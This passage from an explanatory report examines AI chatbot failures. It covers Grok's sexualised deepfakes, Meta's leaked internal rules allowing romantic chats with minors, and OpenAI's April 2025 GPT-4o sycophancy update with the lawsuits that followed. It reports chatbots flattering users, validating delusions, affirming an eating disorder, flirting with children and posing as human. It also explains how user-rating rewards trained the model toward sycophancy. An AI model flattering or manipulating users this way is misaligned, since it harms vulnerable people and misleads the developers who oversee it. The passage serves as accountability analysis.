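xAI could also have foreseen this kind of failure. In 2016, Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that users manipulated into racism and Holocaust denial within about 16 hours. Tay showed that strangers would try to corrupt a public bot, and xAI's own experience in February and May showed how easily a change to its instructions could slip through. The public setting explains why the July failure was so visible and why it escalated so fast. It doesn't explain why the company left the bot running for most of a working day, and carelessness is a better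 explanation for that.

### The sexualised images and the regulators' response

The next major failure involved Grok's image generation and editing tools. In December 2025, xAI made them available to all users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. From late that month, X users could upload or find a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. Most targets were women, but some were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that there were at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

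Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026, and xAI stopped non-paying users from creating or editing images. Grok kept producing the images, and Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". X also announced changes that month to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Virginia calls those statements false or misleading because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still available on Grok.

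In February, May and July 2025, xAI had said that Grok's behaviour was unintended or unauthorised. That defence is harder to make for the sexualised images, because the company chose to launch the feature and had advertised a "spicy mode". AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon both sued on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers built their products so they couldn't produce sexualised images, and that xAI declined to do the same. According to the lawsuit, Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage.

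If Virginia is right, xAI knew which precautions its competitors used and chose not to adopt them, which would be stronger evidence of carelessness than any of the earlier episodes. These are still allegations, and both lawsuits rely heavily on press investigations, so having two of them adds less independent evidence than it might seem to. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

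xAI has also tried to place responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, while other plaintiffs were arguing that the company itself was liable (Stanciuc, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). By late November it had brought at least three such cases. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the burden to fall on the company and has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

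Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in the reports because the bot is either part of the platform or closely tied to it. She also cites press reports,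 based on internal documents, that only two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. As of 3 December, nearly a year after the images began to spread, the Commission had not decided whether X had broken the rules already in force.

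## Meta: the internal chatbot rules on minors

Meta offers chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which it owns. They include Meta AI, a general assistant like ChatGPT, and companion chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out how these chatbots could behave. The rules let them flirt with children. Meta's staff had written and approved these rules, whereas xAI had blamed a coding accident for Grok's Hitler posts a month earlier.

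### What the rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", runs to more than 200 pages. According to the Reuters report, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, it defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. The rules set the limits of what Meta would tolerate, with a caveat that the permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

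The rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and describe the child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One example of a permitted answer was addressed to an eight-year-old. Senator Edward Markey (2025) pointed out in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta's staff had repeatedly written examples of chatbots talking to children, even though the company supposedly bars children from its platforms.

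The rules banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for characteristics such as race, so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could also produce false material if they acknowledged that it was untrue, and the example was an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection. Reuters reported that the rules allowed false medical information. But the rules forbade definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend".

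The rules allowed chatbots to respond to a request for an image of children fighting with a picture of a boy punching a girl, but not with a realistic picture of one child impaling another. Adults, including elderly people, could be shown being punched and kicked as long as nobody died and there was no gore. Chatbots had to refuse requests for naked pictures of Taylor Swift, and the document's suggested response to one such request was a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

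Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that some of the permitted material puzzled her, including the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something offensive and one that produces it. Meta's rules governed what its own chatbot could write, and Douek said the law on this was still unsettled.

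### How a written rule differs from a malfunction

A chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old would have met Meta's internal standards, so the company's ordinary checks could have missed the problem or even helped to preserve it. In contrast, xAI's staff could recognise Grok's posts in July 2025 as a failure because the posts broke xAI's own standards.

If the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training follow a standard like Meta's, a bad rule can affect the product in the following way:

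1. The model gives a flirtatious answer to a user who appears to be a child.
2. A contractor checks the answer against the standard and marks it as acceptable.
3. The developer trains the model on the ratings, which contain no signal to avoid such answers.
4. Testers who use the same standard pass the finished chatbot.

How closely Meta followed this sequence isn't public. Markey asked the company how it used the document in development, and whether staff worked from it when they tried to provoke harmful answers before release. But by Reuters' description of its purpose, the document was much more than a discussion paper. Willison, in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like this some of the best available evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave, and regretted that companies keep them confidential.

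The document is evidence about Meta's precautions, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the company's chatbots caused harm. It can't show how often they had such conversations with children, because a model's behavior can be stricter or looser than its developer's rules. The rules also wouldn't count as an incident under the AIID's definition, because they describe no harm or near harm to an actual person.

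Meta's size is a poor explanation for this episode, because having more users doesn't make a company's lawyers approve a bad rule. Uneven reporting is a more serious problem when comparing Meta with its competitors. Meta's rules became public because Reuters obtained a copy, and competitors' confidential guidelines may have contained passages that would have looked just as bad. The leak is good evidence that Meta was careless, but weaker evidence that it was more careless than its competitors.

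### Was it an error?

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on romantic talk with children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexual role play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them in early August.

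Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company declined to comment on the examples about race, the British royal and violence, and would not release the updated document. The exception for demeaning arguments about race was therefore apparently still in force when Reuters published its report.

The passages on children seem unlikely to have been simply a mistake. Reviewers can miss errors in a long document, but these rules distinguished between romantic and sexual descriptions and between children above and below 13, so someone had thought about where to draw the line. Staff from three parts of the company then approved the rules.

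Internal messages that became public in January 2026 make the explanation even less convincing. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained them for a lawsuit against Meta, and Reuters described them in a report that DZRH News carried as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). They date from early 2024, shortly before or after Meta released its companion chatbots.

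Some of Meta's safety staff objected to building companions for romantic and sexual interactions at all. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that Meta could not defend offering adults romantic chatbots that posed as under-18s. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these chatbots because they sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

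The state alleges that Zuckerberg rejected his safety staff's recommendations. The evidence for this is mixed:

- In a February 2024 message, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance.
- A summary of a meeting on 20 February recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.
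- In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, so the evidence about his views is second-hand, and the state chose which messages to cite. Stone accused Torrez of "cherry-picking" and argued that even this selection showed that Zuckerberg opposed explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it doesn't answer the claim about parental controls or explain why staff were preparing romance chatbots for under-18s.

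In both the messages and the leaked rules, Meta appears to have forbidden explicit sexual content for younger users but allowed romance. The connection between the two is an inference, because none of the messages that Reuters described refers to the wording of the rules. If the inference is right, the passages on children reflected a choice that Meta's staff had been arguing about for more than a year before Reuters asked about it.

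### Evidence from actual conversations

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of how Meta's chatbots behaved in practice. According to DZRH News, it found overtly sexualised characters who were supposed to be underage, and chatbots that took part in sexual role play with users of any age. Some of these conversations contained graphic sexual content that Meta's policies, as Stone later described them, prohibited, so permissive rules can't fully explain the chatbots' behaviour. Fast Company separately reported that some of Meta's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children.

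The same month, the children's advocacy group ParentsTogether Action warned about the dangers of Meta's chatbot, according to Common Dreams. Meta had public warnings about its chatbots and children in April, but the passages on romantic talk stayed in its rules until August. Even if they were included by mistake, the Journal's findings should have prompted someone at Meta to check the rules during those four months.

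Journalists' tests can show that a chatbot is capable of a behavior, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. Survey data give only a rough idea of exposure. Markey cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, in which 72% of American teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once, and about half of those users did so at least a few times a month. The figures cover every company's chatbots and don't show what share of the conversations turned romantic, so nobody can calculate a harm rate for Meta from them.

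The death most closely associated with Meta's chatbots was that of an adult, a retiree who had been chatting with "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious female character. Reuters reported the case on the same day it revealed the rules. According to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, the chatbot convinced him that it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York. He set out to visit, had an accident and died.

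This case fits the AIID's definition of an incident much better than the leaked document does. The man died in an accident, but he probably wouldn't have made the journey without the invitation. The danger came from a companion that convinced him it was human, and a ban on romance with children would not remove that danger. The case supports the product explanation, although Meta chose to offer such a character and could have prevented it from claiming to be real or arranging to meet people.

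### The official inquiries and Meta's changes

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation the day after the Reuters report. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he told Zuckerberg that the Senate subcommittee he chaired would examine whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation of children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He demanded that Meta hand over, by 19 September 2025, every draft and version of the rules, its incident reports, and documents showing who had decided to change the passages, when and why. Those records could settle whether the passages were an error.

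Markey, a Democrat, wrote on 8 September. In September 2023 he had asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, warning that the company was releasing them before it understood the consequences for young people. He had also asked whether Meta had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young people. According to Markey, Meta ignored both requests, though it confirmed that it used teenagers' conversations to train its models. By early 2024 Meta had also received a warning from its own head of child safety, which is stronger evidence of foreseeability than a senator's warning.

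Later that September, the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots and limited their effects on children. They included Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, xAI, Character.AI and OpenAI, which by then faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Such orders gather information for a study and don't accuse the recipients of breaking the law. The choice of companies suggests that the agency saw a problem with the type of product as well as with Meta.

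In late August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers. In October, it announced controls that would let parents switch off their children's private chats with AI characters. If the 2024 messages are accurate, Zuckerberg had rejected much the same safeguard a year and a half earlier. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

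The last change was the most substantial because removing access prevents bad answers for every user whom Meta correctly identifies as a teenager, while retraining a model only makes them less likely. Meta made this change five months after the Reuters report and shortly before the New Mexico trial began. Markey's request went further, covering all of Meta's chatbots and not only the companions.

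### What the New Mexico court decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the companion chatbots came out, and the case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by failing to represent the risks of its platforms accurately to young users. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million.

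The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then heard a second phase without a jury. On 6 August 2026, he found that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people and were a public nuisance (First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*). He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. Neither sum measures harm from chatbots, which the judgment discusses in only four of its 201 numbered paragraphs.

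In those paragraphs, Biedscheid found that the harm on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots in this way. Biedscheid also rejected Meta's apparent surprise that people did so. The company had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its age checks and other safeguards, so it could reasonably have expected them to misuse chatbots too.

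This court finding that the danger was foreseeable is stronger evidence of carelessness than the senators' letters or the state's allegations. But Biedscheid was considering misuse by users and did not mention the leaked rules, which allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child even when no one was misusing it. He also made no finding on how many children had sexualised conversations with chatbots, or on Zuckerberg's part in the 2024 decisions.

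Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The second requirement covers the underage characters that Sinha and Davis had objected to in January 2024.

The order will be difficult to implement because Meta has to know which users are under 18. Biedscheid concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering the company to collect personal data from children under 13 to check their ages. As a partial solution, he ordered Meta to treat users as minors if it believes they are under 18 but can't estimate their exact age, unless they prove otherwise. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the measures (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico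 judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Biedscheid also refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor. Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it finds a violation.

Meta said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the company said it was "confident in our record of protecting teens online". Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the litigation.

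### The national settlement

In a larger case, a coalition of 51 attorneys general, including California's, accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later, subject to court approval. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Because the case settled, the court made no findings on the states' allegations.

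Under the settlement, Facebook and Instagram will by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will also mute their notifications during school hours. Meta (2026) said teenagers can't switch off the daily limits themselves, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The settlement also requires stronger age checks and five years of independent audits.

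The national settlement does not include the court-ordered ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors that New Mexico had won three weeks earlier. Torrez told Fortune that he had hoped a national settlement would contain one (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The settlement does provide an auditor, whereas New Mexico has no independent monitor for its ban. Outside New Mexico, keeping companion chatbots away from teenagers still depended largely on Meta's own decision of January 2026, which the company had described as temporary.

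State officials have begun to address chatbots directly. Torrez was already drafting legislation to extend child safety protections to chatbots before the Oakland trial began. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Meta also still faces thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts over its social media platforms, which the settlement does not directly affect, according to EPIC, an American privacy group.

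## OpenAI: the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began flattering users. It praised terrible business plans, agreed with delusions and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, unlike Meta's internal rules, which had permitted the behaviour behind its scandal. OpenAI released the update anyway because its tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

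### Five days in April

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year. It began releasing the faulty one to users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI expected people to notice little difference, so it made no announcement.

Users soon posted examples on Reddit and X. VentureBeat (2025) reported that when one user asked for an opinion on selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. A third feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. As with Grok, the screenshots can't show how often this happened, and OpenAI published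 no figure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The restoration took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty version for about five days.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), Willison suspected that the system prompt change had removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", although OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. Ten weeks later, xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on a similar instruction to reflect a post's tone. But OpenAI traced the flattery to the model's training, and used the prompt change only as a stopgap.

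OpenAI's first statement, published late on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". It didn't explain how the update had got through testing, and Willison called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

### How user ratings encouraged flattery

OpenAI's explanation centres on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from ratings of its own answers. It works as follows:

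1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses.
2. Several reward signals rate each response. They may measure whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's rules, and whether users like it.
3. OpenAI combines the ratings, giving some signals more weight than others.
4. Training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory and fresher data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

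An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a user asks about a bad business plan and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal prefers honesty, but users prefer flattery. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, then:

**total reward = (1 − w) × primary rating + w × user rating**

| Answer | Primary rating | User rating | Total at w = 0 | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 |
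|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5.8 | 7 |

Training still favours the honest answer at a weight of 0.2, but above 0.375 it favours the flattering one, even though neither rating has changed. Several small changes to the training could each look harmless but together push the model past that point. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, because OpenAI didn't publish its real signals or weights and presented its explanation as an early assessment.

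Thumbs-up ratings are a poor guide to a user's interests partly because they come so early. A user praised for a business plan can rate the answer immediately but may not discover for months that the plan was bad. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model learning to look better to the people evaluating it without giving better answers.

Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, may have made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen cases in which it did, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A plausible reason is that a model with more information about a user's beliefs has more to agree with.

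It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Willison expressed surprise that OpenAI had collected these ratings for a couple of years but had apparently never trained on them in this way before. Yet OpenAI's first statement had described such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps only their use as a separate reward signal was new.

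### Why the checks before launch missed it

OpenAI had four main kinds of check for an update like this one.

| Check | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | A small share of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
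| Expert testers | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Staff looked mainly for help given to malicious users, and also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gave no separate result |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't part of the release process. OpenAI did test for deception and hallucination (stating something false as fact), but it used those tests mostly to track progress, and the results didn't directly block a launch.

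A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If those ratings reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter will also do well in the test, so the good result provided little independent evidence that the update was an improvement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had a bad feeling about the GPT-4o update, but its test results were good, and managers decided to launch it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call", and Willison considered it the biggest mistake of the episode.

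The vagueness of the testers' warning partly excuses OpenAI's decision to release the update. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. A company that stopped every release over a vague doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers, and it mentioned no deadline that prevented this.

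The danger was also foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and in 2023 researchers at Anthropic had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test of whether a new model followed this rule. This is evidence of carelessness, though less serious than at Meta, where staff approved the harmful behaviour in writing.

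Other developers could easily have made the same mistake. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, warned that the same pressures affected other companies' models, including Microsoft's Copilot. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought people had noticed only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered users more subtly might have passed the same checks and drawn no complaints. On that view, the public record overrepresents obvious failures, and companies with no reported incident may also have sycophantic chatbots.

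### What OpenAI promised to change

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to testers who talk to the model;
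- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first promise addresses the decision that went wrong, because it allows testers' doubts to stop a release. OpenAI didn't specify who judges those doubts or how strong they must be, and the promise's value depends on both. The new tests are easier to verify in principle, but they cover a failure the company already knew about. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations wouldn't catch everything.

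In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that some people had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled version while others found it off-putting. A choice of personalities would help people who dislike flattery more than it would help those who like it and are being harmed by it.

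### GPT-4o after the rollback

The rollback removed one update and left in place the earlier GPT-4o, whose sycophancy OpenAI's staff had already been discussing. OpenAI also admitted it hadn't focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In September it began switching sensitive conversations to newer models even when the subscriber had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that share could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

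OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back is difficult to judge. Taking away a chatbot that someone depends on may cause distress, and many subscribers preferred GPT-4o's writing. But OpenAI had learned in April that users' approval of a model is weak evidence that the model is good for them. In October, clinicians working with the company judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for more than three months after publishing those results, relying mainly on the automatic switching to protect users.

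### The Raine case and the suits over GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, including the one he used, and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

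Given the dates, the update OpenAI withdrew can't have contributed to Adam's death. If his parents are right, the version OpenAI restored as more balanced, or one much like it, was already dangerous for a suicidal teenager.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about how it hoped to improve ChatGPT's safeguards, acknowledging that they worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This weakness is different from the one behind the April update, and better-balanced reward signals wouldn't necessarily fix it.

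In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting round the safeguards. The first two points concern whether ChatGPT caused the death. The third is weaker as a defence of the company's precautions because, as the New Mexico judge reasoned in Meta's case, a company that knows teenagers evade its safeguards should expect misuse.

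Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's account of the April episode partly supports this claim, since staff had discussed sycophancy before that update. But it doesn't show what staff knew when the model first came out in May 2024, or that anyone considered it dangerous then.

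Sycophancy is only one of the defects these plaintiffs allege. In a filing attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), their lawyers also object to the chatbot's memory for intimate details, its humanlike displays of empathy, its efforts to prolong conversations and its constant availability. Many users value the memory, empathy and availability, and OpenAI could remove all the flattery without changing those features.

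A Connecticut case, if the estate's account is accurate, is closer to the behaviour that users mocked in April, when GPT-4o validated the beliefs of a user pretending to be delusional. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had validated Soelberg's "paranoid delusions about his own mother", according to Fortune (2025).

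### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had grown from 500 million weekly users in April to more than 800 million, so even a tiny percentage represented many people.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
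| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates could change as its methods improved. The figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT but don't show whether it made anyone's condition better or worse.

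A rough calculation gives a sense of scale for the nine deaths in the post that Musk shared. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so a group of 800 million people with that rate would have about 72,000 suicides a year without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users aren't representative of the world's population, so the true figure could be quite different. But if the chatbot raised or lowered the number by 1%, the difference would be about 720 deaths a year, which nobody could detect by counting lawsuits.

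Once OpenAI knew that roughly a million people a week might be discussing suicide with its product, it could no longer assume that a rare type of bad answer would affect only a few people. The company reported large improvements in GPT-5's answers that month. Mengesha and colleagues used those reported improvements to estimate that the harm rate had fallen.

The incident databases contain very little of this. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists a single record for "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions", with four reports, compared with 46 for one shooting at a Florida university.

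### Where the lawsuits stood in late 2026

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together. OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a coordinating judge could take over. He found them complex and suitable for joint handling, a finding that does not address whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

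The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a separate federal suit by Soelberg's own estate continued after OpenAI failed to have it dropped. The decision to let it continue was also procedural and depended on the suit's overlap with the state case.

In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*,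 2026).

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after he died. Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in late March, more than a month after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, so if the allegations are accurate, the danger did not end with that model.

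Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged. The April episode supports a weaker version of that charge. OpenAI did train the model to win users' approval and released it because they liked it, but Jang said the flattery was unintentional, and the company withdrew the update within days.

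The families' strict liability claims depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts have typically treated software as a service, to which this rule doesn't apply, and it is unclear whether they will extend the rule to chatbots, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families also accuse OpenAI of negligence, for which they would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. A win on negligence would therefore be much better evidence that OpenAI was careless than a win on strict liability.

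When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) on 1 December, the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Their accounts of what ChatGPT did and what OpenAI knew were still allegations.

### Other consumer incidents and the duty to warn police

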